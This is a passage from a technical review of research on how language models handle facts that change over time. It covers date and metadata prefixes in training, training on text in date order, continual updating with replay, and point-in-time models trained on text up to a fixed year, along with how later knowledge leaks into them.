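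On eight standard tests of general ability that have nothing to do with dates, the best TiMoE version averaged 49.6%, while a single GPT-2 trained on all 100 billion tokens averaged 52.5%. Each expert was trained on only 9 to 25 billion tokens, and combining their predictions did not make up for that. By contrast, a date prefix lets a single model learn from all the text.

The system also sorts documents by when a crawler collected them, which keeps later text out of earlier periods but lets older text into later ones. In the earlier example of pages that stay online, the fifth annual crawl held four pages naming A and one naming B. An expert trained on that crawl alone would give A a probability of 80%, and so would a single model with the crawl year as a prefix. For the model to answer B, the developer needs to know when each page was written. *DatedGPT* (2026), which trained twelve models,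 each with a different yearly cutoff, also relied on crawl dates.

### The missing test at larger scale

Adding dates to the training text improved most of the scores in these experiments, usually by a point or two. The largest model trained with dates, the T5 with 11 billion weights, had already learned facts from undated web text and had to connect them to dates afterwards. A model trained with dates from the start of pretraining might learn the connection better, but it might also benefit less, because web pages have less reliable dates than news articles.

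No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a larger model on the same real text with and without document dates. Zhao and Zhu come closest, with models of up to 682 million weights, but they used invented biographies in which every date is exact. In *MAPLE* (2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights from scratch on news, with and without labels for each article's web address, country and continent. They had each article's year of publication but left it out of the labels. *Beyond URLs* (2025) tested web addresses and quality scores as prefixes.

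The design of *MAPLE* would work well for testing dates. Its main comparison gives both models the country with each question, so any difference between them has to come from training. The same comparison with years instead of countries would remove the main doubt about the T5 results. AI companies may have run such tests privately.

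## What other kinds of metadata suggest about dates

Developers can also put labels other than dates in front of a training text. Researchers have tested some of these, especially web addresses, more thoroughly than dates, on models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion weights. The results give some reason to doubt that dates would make training faster in general, but also some reason to expect that they would help a model choose between an old value and a new one. The evidence about speed is much more extensive, because most of the studies measured general ability and didn't check whether models gave current answers about facts that change.

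### Adding web addresses and then removing them

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* introduced MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"). For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line naming the website it came from. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without that line so that it also works when a prompt doesn't include a web address.

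The researchers trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text (80 billion for the largest) and averaged their scores on ten tests of general knowledge, science and common sense. At 1.6 billion weights, the MeCo model scored 56.7% and an ordinary model 55.7%. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. MeCo did better at all four sizes, but the researchers ran each setup only once, and a gain of one point is small. The MeCo model was also no better at predicting text in general, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model.

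Leaving out the cooldown lowered scores far more than adding web addresses raised them. A model that saw addresses throughout training scored only 50.3% on questions without them. A model trained entirely on dated text might have similar trouble with undated questions.

For changing facts, however, a cooldown could undo some of the benefit. If the cooldown text is an undated mixture from all years, it trains the model to give A a probability of 80% again when asked "Where does she work?" A developer could use only recent text in the cooldown, which should move the undated answer toward B. The MeCo experiments didn't include this, but Zhao and colleagues got a similar effect by fine-tuning LLaMA 2 on answers for 2022.

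After the cooldown, putting a website's address at the start of a prompt still affected the model's performance. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A date prefix might therefore also keep working after a cooldown on undated text.

When the researchers replaced each address with a random string, always the same one for the same website, the score was again 56.7%. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning which documents belong together, not from what the addresses mean. When the label was only the ending of the address, such as "org", the score was 56.2%, about half the gain from full addresses. A year also groups documents, but each group is enormous and its documents have little in common.

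### Fine and coarse labels

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. With the full web address placed before each page, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the final score of an ordinary model. Labels for quality, or for topic and format, did not reduce the number of tokens needed. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the MeCo result, and their own MeCo model scored 46.7%, the same as the ordinary one. They suggest that differences in the data, the models or the testing software may explain this.

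*Beyond URLs* repeated the comparison with finer versions of the same labels, and also tried putting them at the end of the text. The scores are averages over nine general tests, in percent:

| Label | Possible values | Label in front | Label at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | one per page | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, coarse | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, fine | about 26 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
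| Topic and format, coarse | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Only the fine labels helped when placed in front of the text. Models trained with the fine quality score or the web address matched the ordinary model after 60 billion tokens, and the one trained with the fine topic label matched it after 80 billion. The researchers think this is because finer distinctions lead a model to represent more of what matters about a document. To check, they trained small classifiers to identify a document's topic from the model's internal values. The classifiers did slightly but consistently better on models trained with fine labels.

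This result is only weak evidence that years would not speed up training. A year looks like a coarse label, but the number of possible values can't be what makes a label fine, because 26 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format did not. A label for the years 2000 to 2025 would also have 26 values. A better reason for doubt is that the year reveals little about most pages, since an explanation of photosynthesis from 2010 reads much like one from 2020.

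Part of the gain may not depend on the label's content. When *Beyond URLs* put the same five meaningless tokens in front of the documents, the score rose to 47.1%. Using the web address and the fine quality score together helped no more than using either alone, so adding a date might not improve general scores if the address is already there. Many news sites also put the publication date in the address, so models trained on full addresses may already have learned something about dates, but none of these studies checked whether they had.

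When a label comes at the end of a text, the model has to predict it from the text, much as time masking makes it predict dates. Placed there, the coarse quality score and the fine topic label each saved about 20% of the training tokens. The fine quality score didn't help, although the model learned to predict it accurately. The researchers suspect that the model specialized too much in that task. Beelen and van Strien saw a similar result with years. Their models became much better at dating newspaper passages but hardly better at anything else.

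All these scores come from questions whose answers rarely change, such as school science problems, so a date adds no information about the answers. Dated training could help a model correctly name a state's governor without changing any score in the table.

### Short prompts

In an experiment with artificial grammars, labels did serious harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from 32 possible grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. They trained one model without labels and others with labels on half of the training strings. Depending on the model, the labels revealed one, three or all five of the choices. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled string and checked whether it completed the string grammatically.

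Given five symbols, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time. The model whose labels revealed three choices succeeded 7% of the time, and the model whose labels revealed all five choices never succeeded. Given 25 symbols, the three models succeeded 82%, 88% and 83% of the time, respectively.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. For a prompt x, a continuation y and a label j,

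P(y | x) = Σⱼ P(y | x, j) P(j | x).

Labels in training make P(y | x, j) easier to learn. But when the prompt has no label, the model must infer the grammar from the prompt, which means estimating P(j | x). Models trained with labels were worse at this. After five symbols, classifiers reading the internal values of the two models with the most detailed labels identified the grammar no better than chance. Longer prompts contain enough clues to make up for this.

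The explanation is probably incomplete. If the models had just misjudged the grammar, they should also have been worse at predicting the next symbol early in a string, but their loss there was almost identical to that of the model trained without labels.

The same formula applies to dates if j is the year. Suppose a model has learned from dated documents exactly when the person worked for A and for B. P(B | question, year) is then 1 for the fifth year and 0 for the other four. "Where does she work?" contains no clue to the year, so a sensible estimate gives each year a probability of one-fifth. The model therefore answers B with a probability of 20%, as it did without dates. Even perfect dated training does not fix the undated question. A longer prompt helps only if it contains clues to the date, the simplest being the date itself.

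In experiments on real text by Fan and colleagues, short prompts removed most of the benefit of web addresses but did not cause a collapse like the one seen with artificial grammars. Web addresses raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% with five worked examples in the prompt, but only from 46.7% to 46.9% with none. Without examples, coarse quality labels lowered the score to 45.8%.

### Labels for how long a text stays valid

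*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) put three labels in front of each document, for its source, its type of content and its stability over time. Stability has four values: ephemeral (stock prices), decaying (software documentation), long-term (history) and evergreen (mathematics). A small language model chose the labels after reading the document and its web address.

Training the 1.6-billion-weight MeCo model on another 8 billion tokens of labeled text raised its average on ten general tests from 52.42% to 53.48%, while the same training without labels lowered it to 51.64%. Smaller models trained from scratch learned about 30% faster with the labels.

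Without the stability label, the average fell by 0.16 points to 53.32%. This was the largest drop from removing any one of the three labels, but it is too small to mean much. One of the ten tests appears to have only 100 questions, and one extra wrong answer on it accounts for 0.10 points of the drop. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the score rose from 36.6% to 37.9% without the label. The labels were also imprecise. In a sample of documents, more capable models agreed with the stability label 75.5% of the time, less often than with the other two.

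Li and colleagues did not test facts that had changed. In principle, a stability label could complement a date by helping a model judge which facts on an old page probably still hold. But the label covers a whole page, and a page about Alaska may name both the governor and the capital, even though the governor changes more often. Even without such a label, the dated T5 models had also learned something about which facts tend to change.

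### Choosing between competing facts

Facts that differ by country are the closest parallel to facts that change over time. Mukherjee and colleagues wrote 1,700 questions, such as which agency publishes census figures, each with different correct answers for two countries. They put one country in the prompt, then the other, and counted a success when the model's preference between the two answers shifted the right way for both.

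When every model's prompt included the country, training with labels for web address and place raised the success rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion weights, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion. Tripling the size of the model helped much more than the labels did. The researchers report larger gains in accuracy on one country at a time, of 6.7 and 9.2 percentage points. But for those gains they compared models that had the labels in both training and the prompt with models that had them in neither, so training alone may not explain them.

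The gains in the success rate are the best evidence from other metadata that dates could help with changing facts. In a separate test on perplexity, the web address alone gave nearly the full benefit, while country or continent alone gave less. A year, like a country, might do little for general prediction and still help a model choose the right value. But the models that answered the census question had also trained with web addresses, so the country label may not explain all of the gain. Labels also could not replace missing text, since models that had seen no documents from a continent did worse on text from there, whatever labels they received.

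Labels that do not speed up training can still have a strong effect on what a model writes. Fan and colleagues amplified this effect by computing the score for each possible next token as

s(no label) + γ [s(label) − s(no label)],

where γ = 1 gives the ordinary effect of the label and larger values exaggerate it. With γ = 1.5 and a label for health articles, GPT-4o rated the model's continuations of medical prompts 9.1 out of 10, compared with 8.0 without the label. With γ = 2 and a label for fashion blogs, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". A year label could likewise change a model's answers without making them correct, so a test has to compare the answers with what was true in that year.

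At least one much larger model has been trained with labels of this kind. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights that uses 11 billion of them for each token and was trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. StepFun put a readable prefix in front of each training text and lists its fields as content type, language, domain and source, with no mention of a date. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict both the prefix and the text, and after that only the text. StepFun gives no results for a model trained without the prefix, so the prefix's benefit at this scale is unknown. Adding a year to such a prefix would be easy if the developer knew when each text was written.

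## Training in date order

A model trained on dated documents still has to guess the year when a question doesn't give one. Date-ordered training, which presents text from oldest to newest, handles such questions more directly. In the example of the two employers, the model would first train on the documents from the four years at A and come to give A nearly all the probability. It would then train on the documents naming B, with no later ones to push it back toward A. If there are enough documents naming B, the model will answer "B" to "Where does she work?", whereas shuffled training leaves B at 20%. The documents don't need to contain dates, as long as the developer knows roughly when each one appeared.

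The model could lose A altogether. Reordering the documents doesn't change their average loss for a given set of weights, so a model that had learned both employers and their dates would do equally well on either order. But training adjusts the weights to one batch at a time, and no document from the fifth year trains the model to retain A.

### Eight years of web pages in order

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) tested date order at a realistic scale. At Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, they trained two models with 6 billion weights, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of web pages from Common Crawl. They trained one on pages in random order and the other on the crawls from 2018 to 2025 in sequence, with about 315 billion tokens for each year. After each year's data, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint,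 and gave it a cooldown of 30,000 training steps. During the cooldown, the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, fell to a tenth of its peak.

The researchers also built a test, KairosQA, from Wikidata. It has 7,167 pairs of a subject and a relation, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach, whose answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. They kept only popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, to reduce the chance that a model had never learned about them. Sports teams, awards, coaching jobs and official positions make up most of the test. Every question names a year. In the main version, the model chooses among four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The wrong answers come mostly from neighboring years.

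The final date-ordered model scored between 32% and 35% on questions about each year from 2018 to 2022, and about 38% on each of the next three years. The shuffled model's accuracy instead peaked for 2015 and 2020, then fell almost to the level of guessing for 2024, although its text included crawls from that year. Its results were nearly the same at every checkpoint, so more training didn't help. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older information dominates because it recurs in crawl after crawl, which fits the averaging account.

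Open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI also did worse on questions about recent years. Some of that decline is unavoidable because a model's training text has an end date, which for Meta's Llama 3.1 is December 2023. Larger models in the same family scored higher throughout but declined in the same way. The date-ordered model did better than all of these models, some of them much larger, on questions about 2023 and later.

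Even so, 38% is a low score. When the date-ordered model wrote its own answers about 2024, it scored about 40 out of 100 for the most popular tenth of the subjects, but only 10 to 15 for the less popular half. KairosQA also doesn't measure how the model answers a question without a year. The researchers tried the undated questions from *Set the Clock*, but the models' scores, from 1.5 to about 10 out of 100, were too close together to support a conclusion.

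Date order did not reduce general ability. On OLMES, a collection of tests of knowledge and language understanding, the shuffled model led for the first half of training, and the date-ordered model caught up in the final third. The early lag may be partly due to the lower quality of older crawls. The 2021 checkpoint scored 73.2% on OLMES after a cooldown on pages from 2024, compared with 71.7% after a cooldown on pages from 2021.

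### Two training sets that cover different years

The main weakness of the comparison is that the two models' training text covered different years, 2020 to 2024 for the shuffled model and 2018 to 2025 for the date-ordered model. Fabre and colleagues explain that they had trained the shuffled model before this project began. They compare the models only on questions up to 2024, and argue that the pages from 2018 and 2019 are lower in quality and so gave the date-ordered model no advantage. They cite the cooldown experiment as evidence, but that experiment compared pages from 2021 and 2024, and it measured general ability.

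The extra year at the other end matters more, because pages collected in 2025 also contain information about 2024. The checkpoint that stopped in 2024 avoids this problem. Like the others, it did best on the year before its text ended, in this case 2023. The shuffled model's performance was already declining for that year. The shuffled model may even have had more text from each year, about 500 billion tokens if its crawls were evenly spread. The mismatch therefore probably doesn't explain the main result, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain.

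It is also unclear how much of the training has to be in date order. Each date-ordered checkpoint had its cooldown, about 5% of the full training run, on pages from its own latest year. The researchers did not try giving the shuffled model a cooldown on recent pages alone, which might have produced much of the same benefit.

### Two failed remedies for forgetting

The date-ordered model did worse on older years than on recent ones, so Fabre and colleagues tried to recover the older facts by averaging the weights of the yearly checkpoints. The scores are percentages of KairosQA questions answered correctly, with four choices:

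| Model | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 34.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Average, mostly recent checkpoints | 32.3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 |
| Equal average | 29.7 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 23.7 |

Both averages did worse than the final checkpoint in every year, including the oldest. Averaging had worked better for Nylund and colleagues, but their tasks did not require a model to state facts.

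The researchers also tried replay, repeating the final model's cooldown with half the text from 2025 and half from educational pages collected in 2020. Multiple-choice scores for older years rose slightly, but scores for 2021 to 2025 fell, and written answers about older years did not improve. Changing the proportions improved scores for one period only by lowering them for the other.

### Why a date-ordered model hardly learns to use dates

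An obvious remedy is to train in date order and also date every document, so that the model could still answer a question about 2012 with the value from 2012. Zhao and Zhu tested this combination with their invented biographies. They made six versions of the training text, three in date order and three shuffled. In each group, one version had the year on every record, one on half the records and one on none. The models had 110, 350 or 682 million weights and went through the text five times.

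The date-ordered model forgot earlier facts even when every record included the year. It answered well about the period it had just trained on, then quickly forgot it, and this cycle repeated on every pass through the text. Starting a question with "In 2005" did not recover the old value. Before the end of its first pass, the shuffled model trained on the same dated records answered well about every year.

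Dates add very little information when the training text is already in order, at most 0.01 bits per record. Two consecutive records about the same person agree 99% of the time in date order, but only about 20% of the time after shuffling. If a person works for employer A for four years and employer B in the fifth, a model trained in date order can keep its loss low by changing its answer once, so training does little to make the answer depend on the year. In shuffled text, a document from the third year may come just before one from the fifth, and the model can predict both employers only by using the dates.

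Measurements inside the models are consistent with this. The date-ordered model processed the year in the question, but the year's effect built up slowly from layer to layer and had little influence on the answer.

### Fewer steps to learn a new value

Date-ordered models were easier to update. Zhao and Zhu trained each model on a single sentence giving someone a new employer, field of study or other attribute, and counted the steps until the new value became more probable than the strongest earlier one. They left the original weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The table gives the median number of steps needed to overwrite a fact, with the date-ordered model first and the shuffled model second:

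| Model size | No dates | Dates on half | Dates on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 51 / 88 | 53 / 75 | 53 / 73 |
| 350 million | 50 / 116 | 50.5 / 94 | 55 / 90 |
| 682 million | 49 / 118 | 50 / 100 | 54 / 87.5 |

Training in date order reduced the number of steps needed by 27% to 58%. The reduction was similar for facts about people who were not in the training text. The date-ordered models needed about 50 steps at every size, while the shuffled models without dates needed more at larger sizes. For facts that changed often, such as employers, the reduction reached 70% in the largest model. The advantage remained with other random starting points and optimizers, and when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

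They also derived a formula for the number of steps N:

N = D / (η A ‖g‖).

D is log P(old value) − log P(new value) before the update, the gap the update has to close. If the model gives the old employer a probability of 90% and the new one 0.1%, D is the natural logarithm of 900, or 6.8.

η is the learning rate. The researchers used Adam, a standard optimizer, whose first step moves every weight in the adapter by about η, however steep or shallow the loss is in that direction.

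g is the gradient at the start. For each weight in the adapter, it gives the rate at which the loss on the new value changes as that weight changes. ‖g‖ is the sum of these rates, ignoring their signs. Since Adam moves each weight by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, the first step raises log P(new value) by about η‖g‖. The old value's probability hardly changes at first, so the gap shrinks by nearly the same amount.

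Later steps close the gap faster than the first one, and the constant A corrects for this. The researchers used the same value, 1.27, for all the models.

Suppose η is 0.00001 and ‖g‖ is 10,000. The first step then reduces the gap by 0.1 and the average step reduces it by 0.127, so closing a gap of 6.8 takes about 54 steps. If ‖g‖ were half as large, it would take about 107.

Across all the models, predicted and observed steps had a correlation of 0.91. Date-ordered models learned faster mainly because their gradients were larger. In the models with 350 million weights and no dates, the gaps were about equal, but the date-ordered model's gradient was 2.71 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that it would need 37% as many steps as the shuffled one, and it needed 43%. The fit is worse for the smallest models with dates on every record, where the predicted figure was 51% and the actual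 figure was 73%. Using a single value of A somewhat exaggerates the advantage of date order, because the best-fitting values are higher for the shuffled models (1.42 to 1.67) than for the date-ordered ones (1.19 to 1.41). The formula does not explain why date order produces larger gradients, although Zhao and Zhu found that most of the difference came from the middle layers.

### Updating a model month by month

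A developer who keeps updating one model with new text trains it in date order, at least from the first update on. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated eleven years of such updates. They pretrained models with 1 and 3 billion weights on a web crawl from May 2013, then continued training on each of the next 113 monthly crawls, up to July 2024. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on all the crawls available at points about two years apart. They measured perplexity relative to a model trained from scratch on all 114 crawls.

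The updates worked best with a peak learning rate about one-thirtieth of that used in the initial pretraining. At that rate, perplexity was 7% above the reference model's on older months and 3% above it on the current month. A rate ten times higher widened these gaps to 22% and 9%. Rates below the best one preserved performance on older months slightly better but made it worse on the current month.

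A low learning rate was not enough to prevent forgetting. In longer runs without replay, the 3-billion-weight model's perplexity on older months was about 9% above the reference. When Li and colleagues took half of each month's text from earlier crawls, the gap fell to 0.7%, while perplexity on the current month rose by about 2%. Giving every month so far an equal share reduced forgetting further, but by the hundredth month only 1% of the text was new, and perplexity on current text was worse. The best compromise combined half old text with a peak learning rate that fell from month to month. On general web text, this matched or beat the models retrained every two years on almost every measure, with 2.6 times less computation. Part of the advantage is that a retrained model can be almost two years old before the next one replaces it.

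The best amount of replay depended on the subject. The table shows how far the 3-billion-weight model's perplexity was above or below the reference on text from the current period, in percent, so lower is better:

| Test text | No replay | Half old text | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2 | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| Stack Overflow answers (programming) | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
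| NumPy documentation | 7.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics answers | 3.0 | −0.8 | −2.5 |

PyTorch, a machine learning library, came out in 2016, so replay used some of the training on pages written before it existed. NumPy, a numerical computing library, is much older, and the early crawls contained more useful text about it. Old mathematics answers also remain correct.

Replay mattered less for Wikipedia. Models trained without it remained competitive even on older versions of articles, and often predicted a given month's version best after training on crawls from years later. Those later crawls still contained many of the same facts. The researchers also wrote questions about changed facts, but their models answered too poorly to give clear results. The benchmark therefore measures how well models predict text from each period, but not whether they answer with a fact's old value or its new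 one.

Öncel and colleagues counted the answers that open models gained and lost when updated, and found that the two rose together. Across all their models and settings, every ten additional answers gained came with about six more lost. Higher learning rates increased both, but the net gain was largest at intermediate rates. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in their crawls were new, so there were many old pages to act as replay.

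More recent methods select which old text to replay instead of fixing its share in advance. *When to Review* (2026) schedules texts like flashcards, so that those the model predicts badly return sooner. *Replay on Demand* (2026) chooses between old and new texts according to how much the model could still gain from each. This worked as well as fixed proportions or better, and the share of old text rose when the model began to forget. Replay can also save training time by allowing a higher learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models on English and then Spanish, and found that replay prevented the forgetting that a high learning rate would otherwise cause.

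### Combining fresh answers with a dated history

Training on shuffled, dated text teaches a model to use the year, while training on date-ordered text teaches it the latest value. Zhao and Zhu combined the two methods. In their design, records from before 2021 keep their dates and come in random order. Records from 2021 to 2024 come in date order for each person, and half of them have no date. Of the arrangements they tried, only this one did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present.

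They repeated the test with 25,000 invented software tools, using version numbers instead of years. When the question gave no version, the model trained with the mixed design gave the right answer for the latest version 98% of the time, compared with 26% for the model trained on the same records fully shuffled. Both models were almost perfect when the question gave the version. In the biography test, the mixed-design model also needed 16% to 44% fewer steps per update than the shuffled one and forgot 5% to 57% less about other people. It also forgot less when updated with dedicated editing methods such as ROME.

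A developer can add a date-ordered training stage to an existing model. The researchers started with the small model trained on shuffled text, which had given the latest value for only 25% of undated questions. They continued training it on records it had already seen, mixing dated records in random order with undated records in date order. Its accuracy on undated questions rose to 93%, and it still answered 98% of dated questions correctly. When they shuffled the same records instead, accuracy on undated questions was 22%. Because the two runs used identical text, this is the clearest evidence that order alone can make a model give current answers.

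They then tried the method on a real model, Gemma 2 9B, with 5,324 facts from KairosQA. The training text combined undated questions about recent years in date order, dated questions about 2001 to 2023, and ordinary web pages. Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on undated questions and from 40% to 99% on questions about past years, while scores on three general tests fell by at most 1.1 points. But the model had been trained on the same facts in question form, so the result doesn't show that it could learn them equally well from web pages in date order.

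The gains also did not extend to facts outside the training mixture. On other KairosQA facts, Gemma lost about a quarter of its correct answers about past years, whether the new text was in date order or shuffled. For a model to keep a fact's history, a developer therefore has to include dated text about that fact. For a general-purpose model, that would require reliable dates for a large share of the web.

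## Models confined to one period, and the difficulty of dating text

Several research groups have tried to sort large amounts of text by date to build point-in-time models, which train only on text available up to a chosen year so that they contain no later information. These models are far weaker than current commercial ones, but the later information that still got into them is some of the best evidence on how text gets misdated.

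### Why anyone wants a model that knows less

Suppose an economist tests whether a language model could have predicted share prices from the news. The model labels headlines from 2008 as good or bad for each company, and the economist compares the labels with the next day's prices. If the model's training text runs to 2024, it includes accounts of the 2008 crash, so the model may label a failing bank's headlines correctly from memory. Economists call this lookahead bias. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2008 does not reliably prevent it, but it cannot arise if the training text really ends in 2007.

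Other researchers want a model that resembles people of an earlier time. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, point out that current models are biased toward modern style and vocabulary when historians use them to study the past. The training text for their model, TypewriterLM, ends in 1913, just before the First World War. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, suggest simulating how people would have responded to a policy, which makes sense only if the simulated people don't know what happened next. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on text from before 1931, partly to see how far a model can generalize beyond its training text. Given a few example programs in Python, a language invented decades later, talkie wrote some very simple new ones.

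It is unclear how much lookahead bias matters in practice. *DatedGPT* tested it on company headlines from 2014 to 2024. When each model labeled only headlines from the year after its cutoff, a label one standard deviation more favorable was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) higher. When the 2024 model labeled all the headlines, the figure was 33.0 basis points. Some of the difference may be due to general ability, since the 2024 model also did slightly better than the earlier ones on tests unrelated to finance. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, ran a similar trading test with models called ChronoGPT-Instruct. Their latest model was not the best in every period, so they concluded that the bias was modest. Kelly and colleagues got better returns from models that had not been trained on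 later text.

### Setting a cutoff and checking it

The five projects dated their text in different ways:

| Model | Weights | Cutoff | Training text | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 1.55 billion | yearly, 1999–2024 | 70 billion tokens | publication timestamps |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | yearly, 2013–2024 | 100 billion tokens each | year of crawl |
| PIT-4B (Kelly and colleagues) | 4 billion | yearly, 2013–2024 | 1 trillion tokens by 2024 | timestamps in a web dataset |
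| talkie | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens | document records and a filter for anachronisms |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | library records |

Kelly and colleagues trained PIT-4B on web pages from FineWeb in date order and saved a checkpoint after each year's pages. They call the dates publication timestamps, but they are almost certainly crawl dates. FineWeb consists of Common Crawl snapshots, and *DatedGPT*, which used an educational subset of it, describes the same kind of date as the time of the crawl.

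Kelly and colleagues treat the cutoff as guaranteed by the dates. The DatedGPT researchers checked theirs by measuring perplexity on news headlines from each quarter. For the 2020 model, perplexity began to rise steadily around the end of its training text, and the other models followed the same pattern. Levine and colleagues did something similar with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, measuring surprise in bits per byte:

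−log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes.

Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. These averages can confirm that most of the training text predates the intended cutoff, but a few later documents would hardly change them.

He et al. tested for specific knowledge instead. They gave each model a list of three successive American presidents and had it fill in the next, then did the same with major events such as the 2003 SARS outbreak. The models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right within their cutoffs, and none right beyond them. However, the model with a 2015 cutoff did not name Barack Obama as the winner in 2008, even though its training text ran seven years past that election. The test could therefore also miss leaked knowledge of later events, since a model can fail to produce a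 fact that its training text covered.

### The cost in ability

ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers won only 12.6% to 16.8% of comparisons with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a slightly larger model trained on 31 times as much text. Kelly and colleagues argue that the disadvantage comes mostly from scale, and that a strict cutoff reduces performance very little. PIT-4B narrowed the gap, averaging 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and basic science, compared with 48.9% for the 2024 ChronoGPT. But Google's Gemma 3 averaged 69.2% at about the same size as PIT-4B, and 58.5% with only 1 billion weights. PIT-4B nearly matched the larger Gemma on physical common sense (78.9% to 80.0%) but fell far behind on easy science questions (54.4% to 81.8%). These models differ in much more than their cutoffs, so the comparison cannot isolate the cutoff's effect.

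Levine and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the twin on average, but performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Errors in scanned text probably account for part of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on machine-scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

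The modern wording of the tests also puts historical models at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues rewrote common-sense questions in 19th-century prose, for example by changing baking cookies to baking biscuits at the hearth. The rewriting raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered that of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 48.2% to 41.2%.

### Later knowledge in old documents

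An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws, although he took office more than two years after the cutoff. The released version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had already removed documents containing phrases that seemed out of place before 1931. They say that later knowledge can enter through modern documents with wrong dates and old works with new introductions or footnotes. Newer scanning software reads old pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

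Luo and colleagues measured these leaks with questions about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Talkie's answers showed some knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, or about nine events out of 1,025. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The test found almost no leaks when an answer also had to give the right year. But both models missed many events from before their cutoffs, so the test probably missed some leaks too.

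Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their source. Library records can date a journal by the year its series began, so a volume printed decades after 1913 may be dated before 1913. This is how the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They had removed other modern additions, such as ownership stamps and web addresses, but these volumes looked like legitimate old text.

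*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure such knowledge in models of recent decades. The study gave models the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether American economic growth had been above 2%. It scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen high-growth quarter above a randomly chosen low-growth one, so guessing would give 0.5. A ChronoGPT model whose training text ended in 2011 still scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, and 0.64 over the whole period. A model can score above 0.5 without any leak if its general associations with dates happen to match good and bad years.

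Seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them did clearly better than ChronoGPT models restricted to text from before each outcome, which together scored 0.48, so the ordinary models remembered something about the outcomes. The result was inconclusive for the small point-in-time models. The researchers compared each model's score on quarters before its cutoff with its score on later quarters. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and every margin of error included zero. If a test cannot detect what a small model learned legitimately, passing it is weak evidence that the model learned nothing from later text.

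When a model's training data is public, searching it is a more reliable way to tell whether the model trained on a document than the common method of measuring how easily the model predicts the document. Arunkumar and colleagues found that ease of prediction mostly reflected the document's period and type. For OLMo 2, they searched the training data for distinctive phrases from statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The latest document they found was from November 2, 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff.

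### Fine-tuning on text from the present

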